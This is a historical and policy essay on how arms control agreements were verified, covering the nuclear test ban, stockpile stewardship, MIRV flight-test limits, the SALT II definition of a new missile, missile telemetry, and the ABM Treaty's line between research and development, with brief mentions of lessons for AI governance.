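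By the time the end of the Cold War made a treaty possible, negotiators had a seismic system that scientists from both sides had already tried, whereas the network scientists proposed in 1958 was never built. Daley sees the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, and would like something similar for AI. But the work took two decades, which he thinks is too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing that countries could begin unofficially.

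The monitoring network cannot resolve a doubtful case. A member can request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, and 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve it. Until then, the CTBTO can only rehearse inspections, and it chose Namibia to host its first full field exercise since 2014.

### Replacing the explosion

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 but kept thousands of warheads, so it needed another way to know whether they would still work as they aged. It created stockpile stewardship, a programme that combined the results of smaller experiments using computer models.

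In a modern warhead, chemical explosives crush a hollow shell of plutonium until a chain reaction begins. A little fusion fuel inside the shell boosts the reaction. The energy from this first stage, called the primary, then compresses and ignites a second stage, which usually provides most of the yield. Scientists can no longer set off the whole sequence, so they study it in pieces:

- In subcritical experiments, held underground in Nevada, they use high explosive to shock small amounts of plutonium and measure how it moves and breaks up. This also shows whether old plutonium behaves differently from new.
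- Powerful X-ray machines take pictures of mock primaries, made with a substitute metal, as they implode.
- At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat a tiny capsule of fusion fuel to conditions otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions. In December 2022 the fuel released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05.
- Supercomputers calculate the full sequence. El Capitan, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, can do more than 1.7 quintillion operations a second.

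Physicists need to check the models against data from real explosions, which gives the United States an advantage. It conducted more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Physicists run a model on an old test and compare its prediction with the recorded data. If the model predicts many different tests correctly without separate adjustments for each, they have some reason to trust it on a warhead that has only aged.

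The laboratories judge a warhead by comparing a margin with an uncertainty. The margin, *M*, is the difference between the energy the primary should produce and the minimum that will ignite the second stage. The uncertainty, *U*, covers possible errors in both figures. *M*/*U* needs to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second stage needs 5 units of energy and the model predicts 8. With an uncertainty of 1, the ratio is (8 − 5)/1 = 3. If ageing lowers the prediction to 7 and raises the uncertainty to 1.5, the ratio falls to (7 − 5)/1.5 ≈ 1.3. The engineers would want to correct this, and could replace an ageing part or increase the margin, for instance by supplying fresh fusion gas more often. The ratio's weakness is that *U* is itself an estimate and cannot include a flaw that nobody has thought of.

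Official reviewers have generally found that the United States can maintain its existing nuclear warheads without test explosions. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academies concluded in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the country could keep its confidence in those warheads without testing, provided it paid for the work. In 2009 the JASON group of independent scientists found that the weapons laboratories could extend the warheads' lives for decades using methods like those they already had. A second National Academies panel, with ten more years of experience to draw on, reached the same conclusion as the first in 2012. The laboratory directors also report every year on whether the country needs a test, and they had not asked for one by the time President Trump ordered new testing in October 2025.

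These findings apply to warheads whose designs the United States has already tested. The case for relying on simulation is weaker for new designs, because the old test data become less relevant the further a design departs from those tested. In the 2000s the government planned a Reliable Replacement Warhead that it hoped to certify without a test. JASON reviewed the plan in 2007 and found that certification was not yet assured, and Congress stopped funding it. So the treaty's aim of ending the development of "advanced new types" of nuclear weapons has been partly met in the United States, even though the Senate rejected the treaty, because caution about untested designs had much of the effect that a ban on design would have had.

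Despite the test ban, the United States has made its existing warheads more effective through changes that did not require nuclear explosions. Engineers gave the B61 bomb a guided tail that makes it more accurate, and they fitted the W76 submarine warhead with a fuze that times the detonation better. In 2017 the analysts Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the power of US ballistic missiles to destroy hardened targets such as silos.

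### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi expected a test ban to have a deeper effect. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as documents and equations. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and from each other, and cannot fully write down.

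MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, who told them that computer models were only approximations and that someone had to judge which simplifications were harmless and when a result looked wrong. Designers had developed this judgement by predicting what a device would do, watching the test and finding out how far off they were. Without tests, new designers don't get that feedback, and the people who did get it retire. A physicist who was 30 at the last American test is now about 64. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped as well, the world could in an important sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons, although someone could later invent them again.

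They found support in the history of the first bombs. Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries first had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years no matter how much the designers know.

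An American mishap shows the effect more clearly. In the 2000s, engineers renewing the W76 warhead needed a material code-named Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. Government auditors reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had left. The engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving records, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had not recognized. The problem was in manufacturing, not design, and the engineers solved it, but doing so took time and a good deal of money.

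The best counterevidence is an experiment at Livermore in the 1960s, in which young physicists with no weapons background and no access to secrets designed a bomb that experts thought would have worked. They never built it, so the experiment is little evidence about manufacturing, and a simple fission bomb is much easier than a light two-stage warhead. Stewardship also partly answers MacKenzie and Spinardi. Designers still predict the result of a subcritical experiment or a laser shot and then see it, so they get some of the feedback they used to get, though never from a whole weapon.

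Fading skill probably makes ambitious new designs harder over time, but it has not made existing weapons unusable. It also affects countries unequally. A state with a thousand tests on file and the best computers loses less than its rivals, so it has good reason to want the ban to last. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) made this point when Trump proposed to resume testing. They expected that if the United States tested, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

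### Accusations and threats, 2023 to 2026

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had never ratified it, and said that Russia would not test unless the Americans did.

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department handles warhead tests, and that some people took him to mean missiles. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would be "noncritical" and would not be nuclear explosions.

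The administration gave a fuller explanation in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told the Geneva conference that the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. In the speech, published as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he repeated an earlier US finding that Russia had carried out supercritical tests. He also accused China of a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to muffle its explosions. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny testing.

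Outside experts could not determine whether the accusation was true. On the day of the speech, Floyd said that the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later he added that stations had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, too weak to identify their cause with confidence from those data alone. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It found a signal with some features of an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them.

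Exploding the device in an underground cavity, known as decoupling, would make such a test very hard to detect. The 2012 National Academies panel, as Liang summarises it, expected a cavity in hard rock, such as the rock at China's Lop Nur site, to reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test there would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. But 300 tons is below the network's worldwide detection threshold even without a cavity.

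How much such tests matter depends on what a state could learn from them. The 2012 panel's answers, again from Liang, were these:

| Yield | Possible uses |
|---|---|
| Barely supercritical | Safety tests, some problems in design codes, some fission weapons without boosting |
| Under 100 tons | Safety tests, developing low-yield fission weapons without boosting |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, some designs never tested before, compact weapons |

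A state with mature weapons would gain little from cheating at the bottom of this range. Cheating at the top is more worrying because a state could make the kind of improvement the treaty was meant to prevent, and part of the top of the range lies below the 500-tonne threshold.

By the autumn of 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear testing, and North Korea was still the only one to have declared a nuclear test this century. In September the US NNSA, the agency in charge of the warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). In November Floyd was still warning of a "domino effect" (Sputnik, 2026).

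The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to open their old test sites to one another voluntarily instead of waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In 2023, the head of the NNSA suggested that countries could let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Detectors a few metres from an experiment could show whether it had stayed subcritical, which the monitoring network cannot do from hundreds of kilometres away. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays a CNN report that American and Chinese officials have talked about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first. The talks are informal, and the two sides have not agreed to any visits.

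## Missile flight tests, multiple warheads and the SALT II rule on new types

Nuclear test bans restricted work on warheads, and governments have also tried to restrict improvements to the missiles that carry them. They again began with testing, because rivals can observe long-range flight tests from a distance. In the late 1960s some American officials hoped that limits on flight tests would stop one improvement, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), before either superpower deployed it. They failed, and within about ten years both sides had thousands of such warheads.

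The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. A MIRVed missile carries several on a platform, often called a bus, with its own computer and small rocket engines. After the main engines burn out, the bus lines itself up with a target, releases a re-entry vehicle (a warhead in its heat-resistant shell), changes course and releases the next. Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives, that this design let the United States double or triple the number of warheads on its existing missiles. A major justification was that many warheads could swamp Soviet missile defences.

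MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys. In 1969 the US arms control agency predicted that the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads to each of its heavy SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union would still have its other missiles.

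### The last point anyone could check

Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show how many warheads the missile carries. Herbert Scoville, a former head of science at the CIA, told a Senate subcommittee that engineers could replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the missile's outward appearance. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) quotes him as saying that inspectors would need the right to visit any deployed missile at short notice and then to open the re-entry vehicle or X-ray it at close range. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse this and doubted that the United States would accept it either.

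Flight tests could be observed because the bus had to manoeuvre and release its re-entry vehicles in the open. As with warheads, neither the American nor the Soviet armed forces were likely to rely on an untested design. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in the Congressional Record that both nations could police a test ban "on their own".

The opportunity to limit MIRVs by banning flight tests was brief. The United States first tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next year. After enough successful flights, the country would have a usable weapon, and a rival could no longer tell from the outside which missiles carried it.

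### Two incompatible proposals

Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency and led the American delegation to the SALT talks, wanted both sides to "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. He warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep MIRVs because they thought the weapons would preserve an American lead. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 land- and submarine-based missiles a year, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), and Kissinger regarded MIRVs as a crucial counterweight. Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, neither delegation brought up MIRVs.

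Others in Washington supported a ban. In a State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) advised that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Senator Edward Brooke calling for an immediate suspension of deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind the president, but it put pressure on him to offer something.

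In April 1970 the two governments made these proposals:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests of MIRVs | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side's proposal allowed the work that side most needed to do. The American proposal would have let the United States manufacture and store the MIRVs it had already tested, while preventing Soviet engineers from testing any. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing while the Americans left their MIRVs undeployed. Neither government could have checked the other's production or deployment without inspections.

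Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American proposal to satisfy Congress and fail in Moscow. The other conditions support this reading, since the United States also asked to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, to restrict their improvement and to have early-warning radars dismantled.

In December 1970, a committee of outside advisers chaired by the lawyer and former diplomat John McCloy tried again to persuade Nixon to seek a flight-test ban. It told him that the United States had never offered such a ban without on-site inspection, and that inspections would add little confidence. It suggested adding a test ban to the Soviet proposal. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December that the Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" and did not seem serious about negotiating.

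By then the United States had completed its tests. Potter dates its first deployment to mid-1970, while Kieninger puts it about a year later. The McCloy committee openly counted as an advantage that a ban might freeze Soviet work at a "primitive level compared to our own", which also gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

The committee's letter also shows that a flight test can be easier to detect than to interpret. The committee told Nixon that Soviet MIRV testing had begun, but conceded that the evidence from SS-9 tests was inconclusive. The SS-9 had already flown with a cluster of three warheads, and American analysts were trying to work out whether a new version could aim them separately. The Soviet Union never deployed MIRVs on the SS-9, and Kieninger dates its first MIRV tests to the summer of 1973. A test ban would therefore have needed an agreed way to tell a MIRV from a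 simple cluster.

### Regrets and doubts

The first SALT agreement, in May 1972, capped the number of missile launchers but did not restrict MIRVs. At the time, the American missile force had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet force about 3,700. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

Once American MIRVs were in place, Kissinger tried to keep the Soviet Union from putting MIRVs on its land-based missiles. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he gave Nixon three options in the spring of 1973, one of which would have barred these Soviet MIRVs and preserved the American advantage. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev rejected a freeze of this kind in May. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to put it forward.

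In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Five years later he told the Senate that the United States and the Soviet Union would both have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. William Hyland, a member of his staff, thought the decision to leave them unrestricted had damaged American security. But lack of foresight cannot fully explain that decision. Arms Control Wonk points out that in July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum describing how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American land-based missiles.

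Others doubt that a deal was ever possible. In 1983 Kissinger wrote that Soviet negotiators had ignored American hints about a MIRV ban. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, wrote that the Americans were not eager for a ban and had attached an inspection demand they knew Moscow could not accept. He also recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to propose banning something only the Americans had.

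The Soviet Union had good reasons to reject even a sincere offer. It had turned down a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, when it was behind, because a freeze would have preserved American superiority. A MIRV test ban would have had a similar effect. Under such a ban, the United States would have given up its main advantage while the Soviet Union had more missiles. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American notes from that May, estimated that the United States could not race the Soviet Union in offensive missile numbers until 1978.

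Potter questioned whether MIRVs were as dangerous as their critics thought. By 1969 almost 30% of American strategic launchers were on submarines, which an attacker could not easily find, so putting MIRVs on them increased the number of warheads that would survive a first strike. He thought the Soviet Union had more to fear, because about three-quarters of its force was on land. He believed the most useful ban would have covered only MIRVs on missiles in silos.

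There is strong evidence that the Nixon administration never made a serious offer, but only weak evidence that the Soviet Union would have accepted one. Kieninger thinks the United States missed a chance, but concedes that nobody knows how Moscow would have answered Smith's plan. The talks began in November 1969 and the United States finished testing in the summer of 1970, so negotiators had well under a year to agree on a test ban before one side had a finished weapon.

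### Defining a new missile in numbers

The second SALT treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, allowed MIRVs but capped the number of launchers for them. The negotiators counted missiles by type so that no one would have to look inside them. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one that carried a single warhead.

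The treaty also stopped either side from adding warheads to existing types of land-based missile beyond the highest number already tested. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists these limits, including ten for the heavy Soviet SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III, though the United States promised to keep the Minuteman III at three. A country could otherwise have practised releasing more warheads by putting the bus through extra release manoeuvres with nothing to release, so the treaty counted each such manoeuvre as the release of a warhead.

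SALT II's most ambitious qualitative limit was on new missiles. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it had to be "light", meaning no heavier than the Soviet SS-19. This allowance left room for weapons already planned, and the United States intended to use its own for the MX missile.

A missile counted as new if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these features:

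- the number of stages, or the type of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage
- its length or largest diameter, by more than 5%
- its launch-weight, the weight of the fully loaded missile, by more than 5%
- its throw-weight, by more than 5%. This is roughly the weight of everything the missile sends towards its targets: the re-entry vehicles, the bus and any decoys.

Suppose that engineers modify an invented missile first tested in 1975:

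| Feature | 1975 version | Modified version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and propellant | 3, solid | 3, solid | None |
| Length | 20.0 m | 20.6 m | +3% |
| Largest diameter | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | None |
| Launch-weight | 40.0 tonnes | 41.6 tonnes | +4% |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,060 kg | +6% |

The modified missile's throw-weight alone makes it a new type. If the country has already used its exception, it may not even flight-test the missile. If engineers reduce the throw-weight to 1,040 kg, the missile is legal. They can't reach 1,060 kg through two smaller changes, because the comparison is always with missiles tested by May 1979. A large decrease also counts as a difference, although the treaty made allowances for missiles that were lighter because they carried fewer warheads or decoys.

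SALT II let each side build one new missile and adjust its design during flight tests. The stages and propellants had to match those of the first missile launched. The size and weight could change until the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, but in the last twelve of those launches no measurement could vary by more than 10%. After that, the 5% rule applied to the finished design.

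The listed features do not include accuracy. Suppose the engineers keep the throw-weight at 1,040 kg but install a guidance system that halves the average distance by which a warhead misses. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a silo rises with yield^(2/3) and falls with the square of the miss distance. Halving the miss distance makes the warhead four times as effective, the same gain as an eightfold increase in yield. The rule would allow this improvement but prohibit an extra 20 kg of throw-weight, which is much less dangerous.

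The negotiators had chosen features that a rival could measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a measurable limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations on AI training runs. The new-type rule also left out submarine missiles, and in the 1980s the United States developed the much more accurate Trident II.

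### Listening to missile tests

Satellite photographs could help show a missile's length and diameter. Analysts relied heavily on telemetry, the performance data a missile transmits during a test flight, to estimate its weight. Engineers need these signals because they rarely recover the missile intact, but a rival with the right antennas can record them too.

The signals can include acceleration, the pressure in the engines and the rate at which they use fuel. From these an analyst can estimate thrust, and then mass, since mass equals thrust divided by the acceleration the missile's instruments measure. Suppose the last stage of the invented missile produces 60,000 newtons of thrust just before it burns out, and its instruments report an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared. The remaining mass is

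60,000 / 30 = 2,000 kg.

If the empty stage weighs 940 kg, the throw-weight is 1,060 kg. But a 3% error in the total mass of 2,000 kg is 60 kg, which is 6% of the original missile's 1,000 kg throw-weight. A small mistake by the analyst could therefore make a legal modification look like a new type, or hide a violation.

A country can prevent such calculations by encrypting its telemetry. SALT II allowed encryption in general but prohibited it "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". The testing country decided which signals to encrypt, and its rival could not read them to check whether they were needed for verification. A government that complained also risked revealing what its antennas could pick up. Under the treaty, the two sides could discuss complaints in a joint commission, but no outside body could rule on them.

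### Was the SS-25 new?

The Soviet Union chose the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, as the one new type it was allowed. In 1983 it began testing another missile, the SS-25, which carried a single warhead and travelled on a truck. Soviet officials said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a solid-fuelled missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration said it was a second new type, because by American estimates its throw-weight differed from the SS-13's by more than 5%.

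Soviet officials disputed the American figure for the older missile. The United States had watched many of the SS-13's tests years before the two countries agreed on the 5% rule, and the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from the SS-25. The argument therefore depended on two estimates, and each government had better information about its own missiles than it was willing to share.

The administration also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it really was a modified SS-13. Under the treaty, an existing type of single-warhead missile with a device for aiming its warhead could not carry a re-entry vehicle that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and a re-entry vehicle of 400 kg, for example, would have a lot of unused capacity, which its owner might later use for more warheads. The two governments never settled the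 dispute.

SALT II never took legal effect because the United States did not ratify it. President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both countries still kept to its terms until 1986, a year longer than the treaty would have lasted. In May 1986 President Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. That November the United States exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

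### Telemetry after SALT II

The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with encryption much more directly. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests unencrypted. Each also had to give the other recordings of the data and the information needed to interpret them, so analysts no longer had to guess what a signal measured.

START I used test data to count warheads as well. As the text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation, sets out, a new type of missile generally counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had been tested with. That alone would have let a country test a powerful missile with one small warhead and add others later. For a new missile with a single re-entry vehicle, negotiators therefore set a minimum: 40% of the throw-weight, divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded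 down. If the missile with a throw-weight of 1,060 kg had flown with one re-entry vehicle of 100 kg, the calculation would be

0.4 × 1,060 / 100 = 4.24,

and the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads.

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, did not limit throw-weight, so inspectors had less need of telemetry. The United States and Russia agreed to exchange data on no more than five launches each a year, mainly to reassure each other. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. New START's requirement to share recordings and explain what the signals mean ended when the treaty expired in February 2026, though each country can still listen to the other's tests.

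## The ABM Treaty and the line between research and development

Seven years before SALT II defined a new missile by its measurements, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to broader limits on weapons for shooting missiles down. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, capped the number of interceptors each country could deploy and banned the development of several more advanced kinds of defence. It did not restrict research, but its text did not define where research ended and development began.

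### Why limit a defence?

Many nuclear strategists believed that neither superpower would attack as long as the other could strike back, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Missile defences could save lives, but the argument for restricting them was that they could upset this balance even if they could not stop a full attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one of them builds a defence able to stop 300. If its rival attacks first, 700 warheads get through and the defence makes little difference. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 800 warheads, its rival has only 200 left to retaliate with, and the defence can stop them all. A mediocre defence is most useful to a country that strikes first, so in a crisis it gives each side a reason to attack before the other does.

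Supporters of the treaty also hoped to slow the race in offensive missiles, since a country facing a nationwide defence would want more warheads to get through it. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Henry Kissinger telling members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The United States had indeed justified MIRVs partly by pointing to Soviet defences. But both countries kept adding warheads after 1972, and by 1990 each had more than 11,000 strategic nuclear weapons. The treaty's defenders reply that the totals would have been higher without it, which is plausible but impossible to check.

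Under the treaty, each country could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area, according to NTI. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress voted to close the site almost as soon as it was fully working, and the army took it out of service in February 1976.

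Article I of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, prohibits both a nationwide defence and "a base for such a defense", because a cap on interceptors would not have prevented a breakout. A country could have stayed under the cap while it built the large radars, which take years, and developed interceptors that it could later produce in bulk.

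The rules on radars were especially detailed. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, which made them of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. The negotiators also limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), a radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million, with some exceptions. A radar with an average power of 100,000 watts and a 30-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit.

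### The bans, stage by stage

Article V contains the treaty's main limits on improvement. Each country promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile equipment on land. Each country could still develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers in total across its ranges. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

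The treaty placed some qualitative limits even on fixed systems. It barred both countries from developing launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded rapidly, or interceptors with several independently guided warheads. Any of these would have let a country intercept far more incoming missiles with its 100 launchers.

The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles. Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty, covered future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". If either country created such a system, the two governments would have to discuss limits on it and agree to amend the treaty. In its June analysis for Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that neither country could deploy such a system without an amendment.

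The treaty therefore treated different kinds of defence differently at each stage of work:

| Kind of defence | Laboratory research | Development and field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, using interceptors and radars | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Allowed within the caps |
| Fixed on land, using new technology | Allowed | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned without an amendment |
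| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land, using interceptors and radars | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land, using new technology | Allowed | Disputed from 1985 | Banned without an amendment |

Article VI blocked another way to build a nationwide missile defence. Both countries had missiles for shooting down aircraft, and the Soviet Union had a great many. A country might have improved these until they could also stop nuclear warheads, while still calling them air defences. The treaty therefore banned giving non-ABM weapons and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode".

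The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode", so the American delegation announced its own interpretation in April 1972. It would count a missile as tested in that mode if, for example, the missile was flown against a target with a trajectory like a strategic missile's, or flew higher than it would need to intercept aircraft. This unilateral statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

### Where research ended

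During the Senate's 1972 hearings on the treaty, Senator Henry Jackson pressed officials to define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied that the ban began when a country started field-testing a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working version of a device that engineers build to test whether the parts work together. Design work and laboratory tests remained legal. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) later credited Jackson's questions with drawing out clear guidelines.

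Smith said verification was an important reason for choosing this point. Satellites and other national technical means could not reliably detect laboratory work, but they would probably detect an outdoor test. He added that the Soviet delegation understood "development" the same way. As with nuclear testing and missile flights, the ban started roughly where outsiders could observe the work.

The line was less clear in practice. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* pointed out that some of the testimony suggested a looser meaning of "development". The bigger problem was deciding what counted as a component. Under the State Department's analysis, devices that assisted an ABM system were legal "adjuncts" if they could not substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar.

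The US Defense Department used this exception in the 1980s, when it fitted a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope for tracking warheads and called it the Airborne Optical Adjunct. The aircraft was legal if the telescope only helped an ABM radar, but it was an illegal airborne component if the telescope could do the radar's job. A satellite photograph would not have shown which it was.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

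The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could discuss possible violations. It met in private and had no inspectors and no power to rule on disputes. Either government could raise questions based on its satellite observations, and the other could volunteer information in reply. The commission could also work out procedures and discuss amendments.

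One of its more successful cases began in 1973, when American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defence radar operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. The radar might have been there for safety, or the Soviets might have been testing it for a role in missile defence. The United States raised the matter, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The two countries agreed on a more precise definition of testing "in an ABM mode" in 1978, and on tighter rules for operating air-defence equipment during ABM tests in 1985.

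These negotiations turned a vague phrase into rules that each side could check, but they took more than a decade and required both governments to want the question settled.

### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", included research on lasers and other weapons in space. Until then, American officials had generally said that the ABM Treaty banned field tests of any such weapon.

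*SDI and the ABM Treaty*, by the legal scholar Leon Irish (1986), recounts how the Reagan administration changed its position in October 1985. On 4 October senior officials met privately and adopted a new, broad interpretation, under which the treaty allowed the development and testing of space-based defences that used new technology. Two days later Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced it on television. Smith said that this would make the treaty "a dead letter". After a heated meeting on 11 October, Reagan settled on a compromise in which his administration would call the broad interpretation legally correct but, for the time being, run SDI under the narrow one.

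Under both readings, research was legal and neither side could deploy a space-based laser without amending the treaty. The dispute was over development and testing.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based his argument first on Article II, which defines an ABM system as one meant "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. He argued that the list limited the definition to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. On that view, a laser was not an ABM component, and Article V did not apply to it.

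Supporters of the narrow reading answered that Article II defines a system by what it does. They argued that the article's list only describes the equipment of the time, and that the word "currently" would serve no purpose if the list could never change. The political scientist Frances Harbour reports in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov explained the word in much the same way in 1976. He said "currently" had suited the ABM Treaty because the treaty had no time limit and the negotiators expected new kinds of systems.

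Sofaer's better argument came from Agreed Statement D. He argued that the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about new technology if the treaty already covered it. The statement also refers to systems "created in the future" and requires an agreement only on limiting them, which suggests that a country could create and test them first.

But the opening words of Statement D tie it to Article III, which allows a few fixed, land-based systems. A country could legally develop and test a fixed laser at a test range, so it made sense to discuss what would happen once a country had created one. Statement D also uses the terms "ABM systems" and "components" for future devices, the same terms that Article V uses for what it bans in space. Raymond Garthoff, one of the American negotiators, conceded that the narrow reading made parts of the treaty redundant, but said that Sofaer's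 reading did too.

Irish thought that the text alone favoured the narrow reading, but that Statement D made the broad reading stronger overall. He also argued that if the two governments had understood the treaty differently, each was bound only by the minimum they had both accepted. But the negotiating records were still secret when he wrote.

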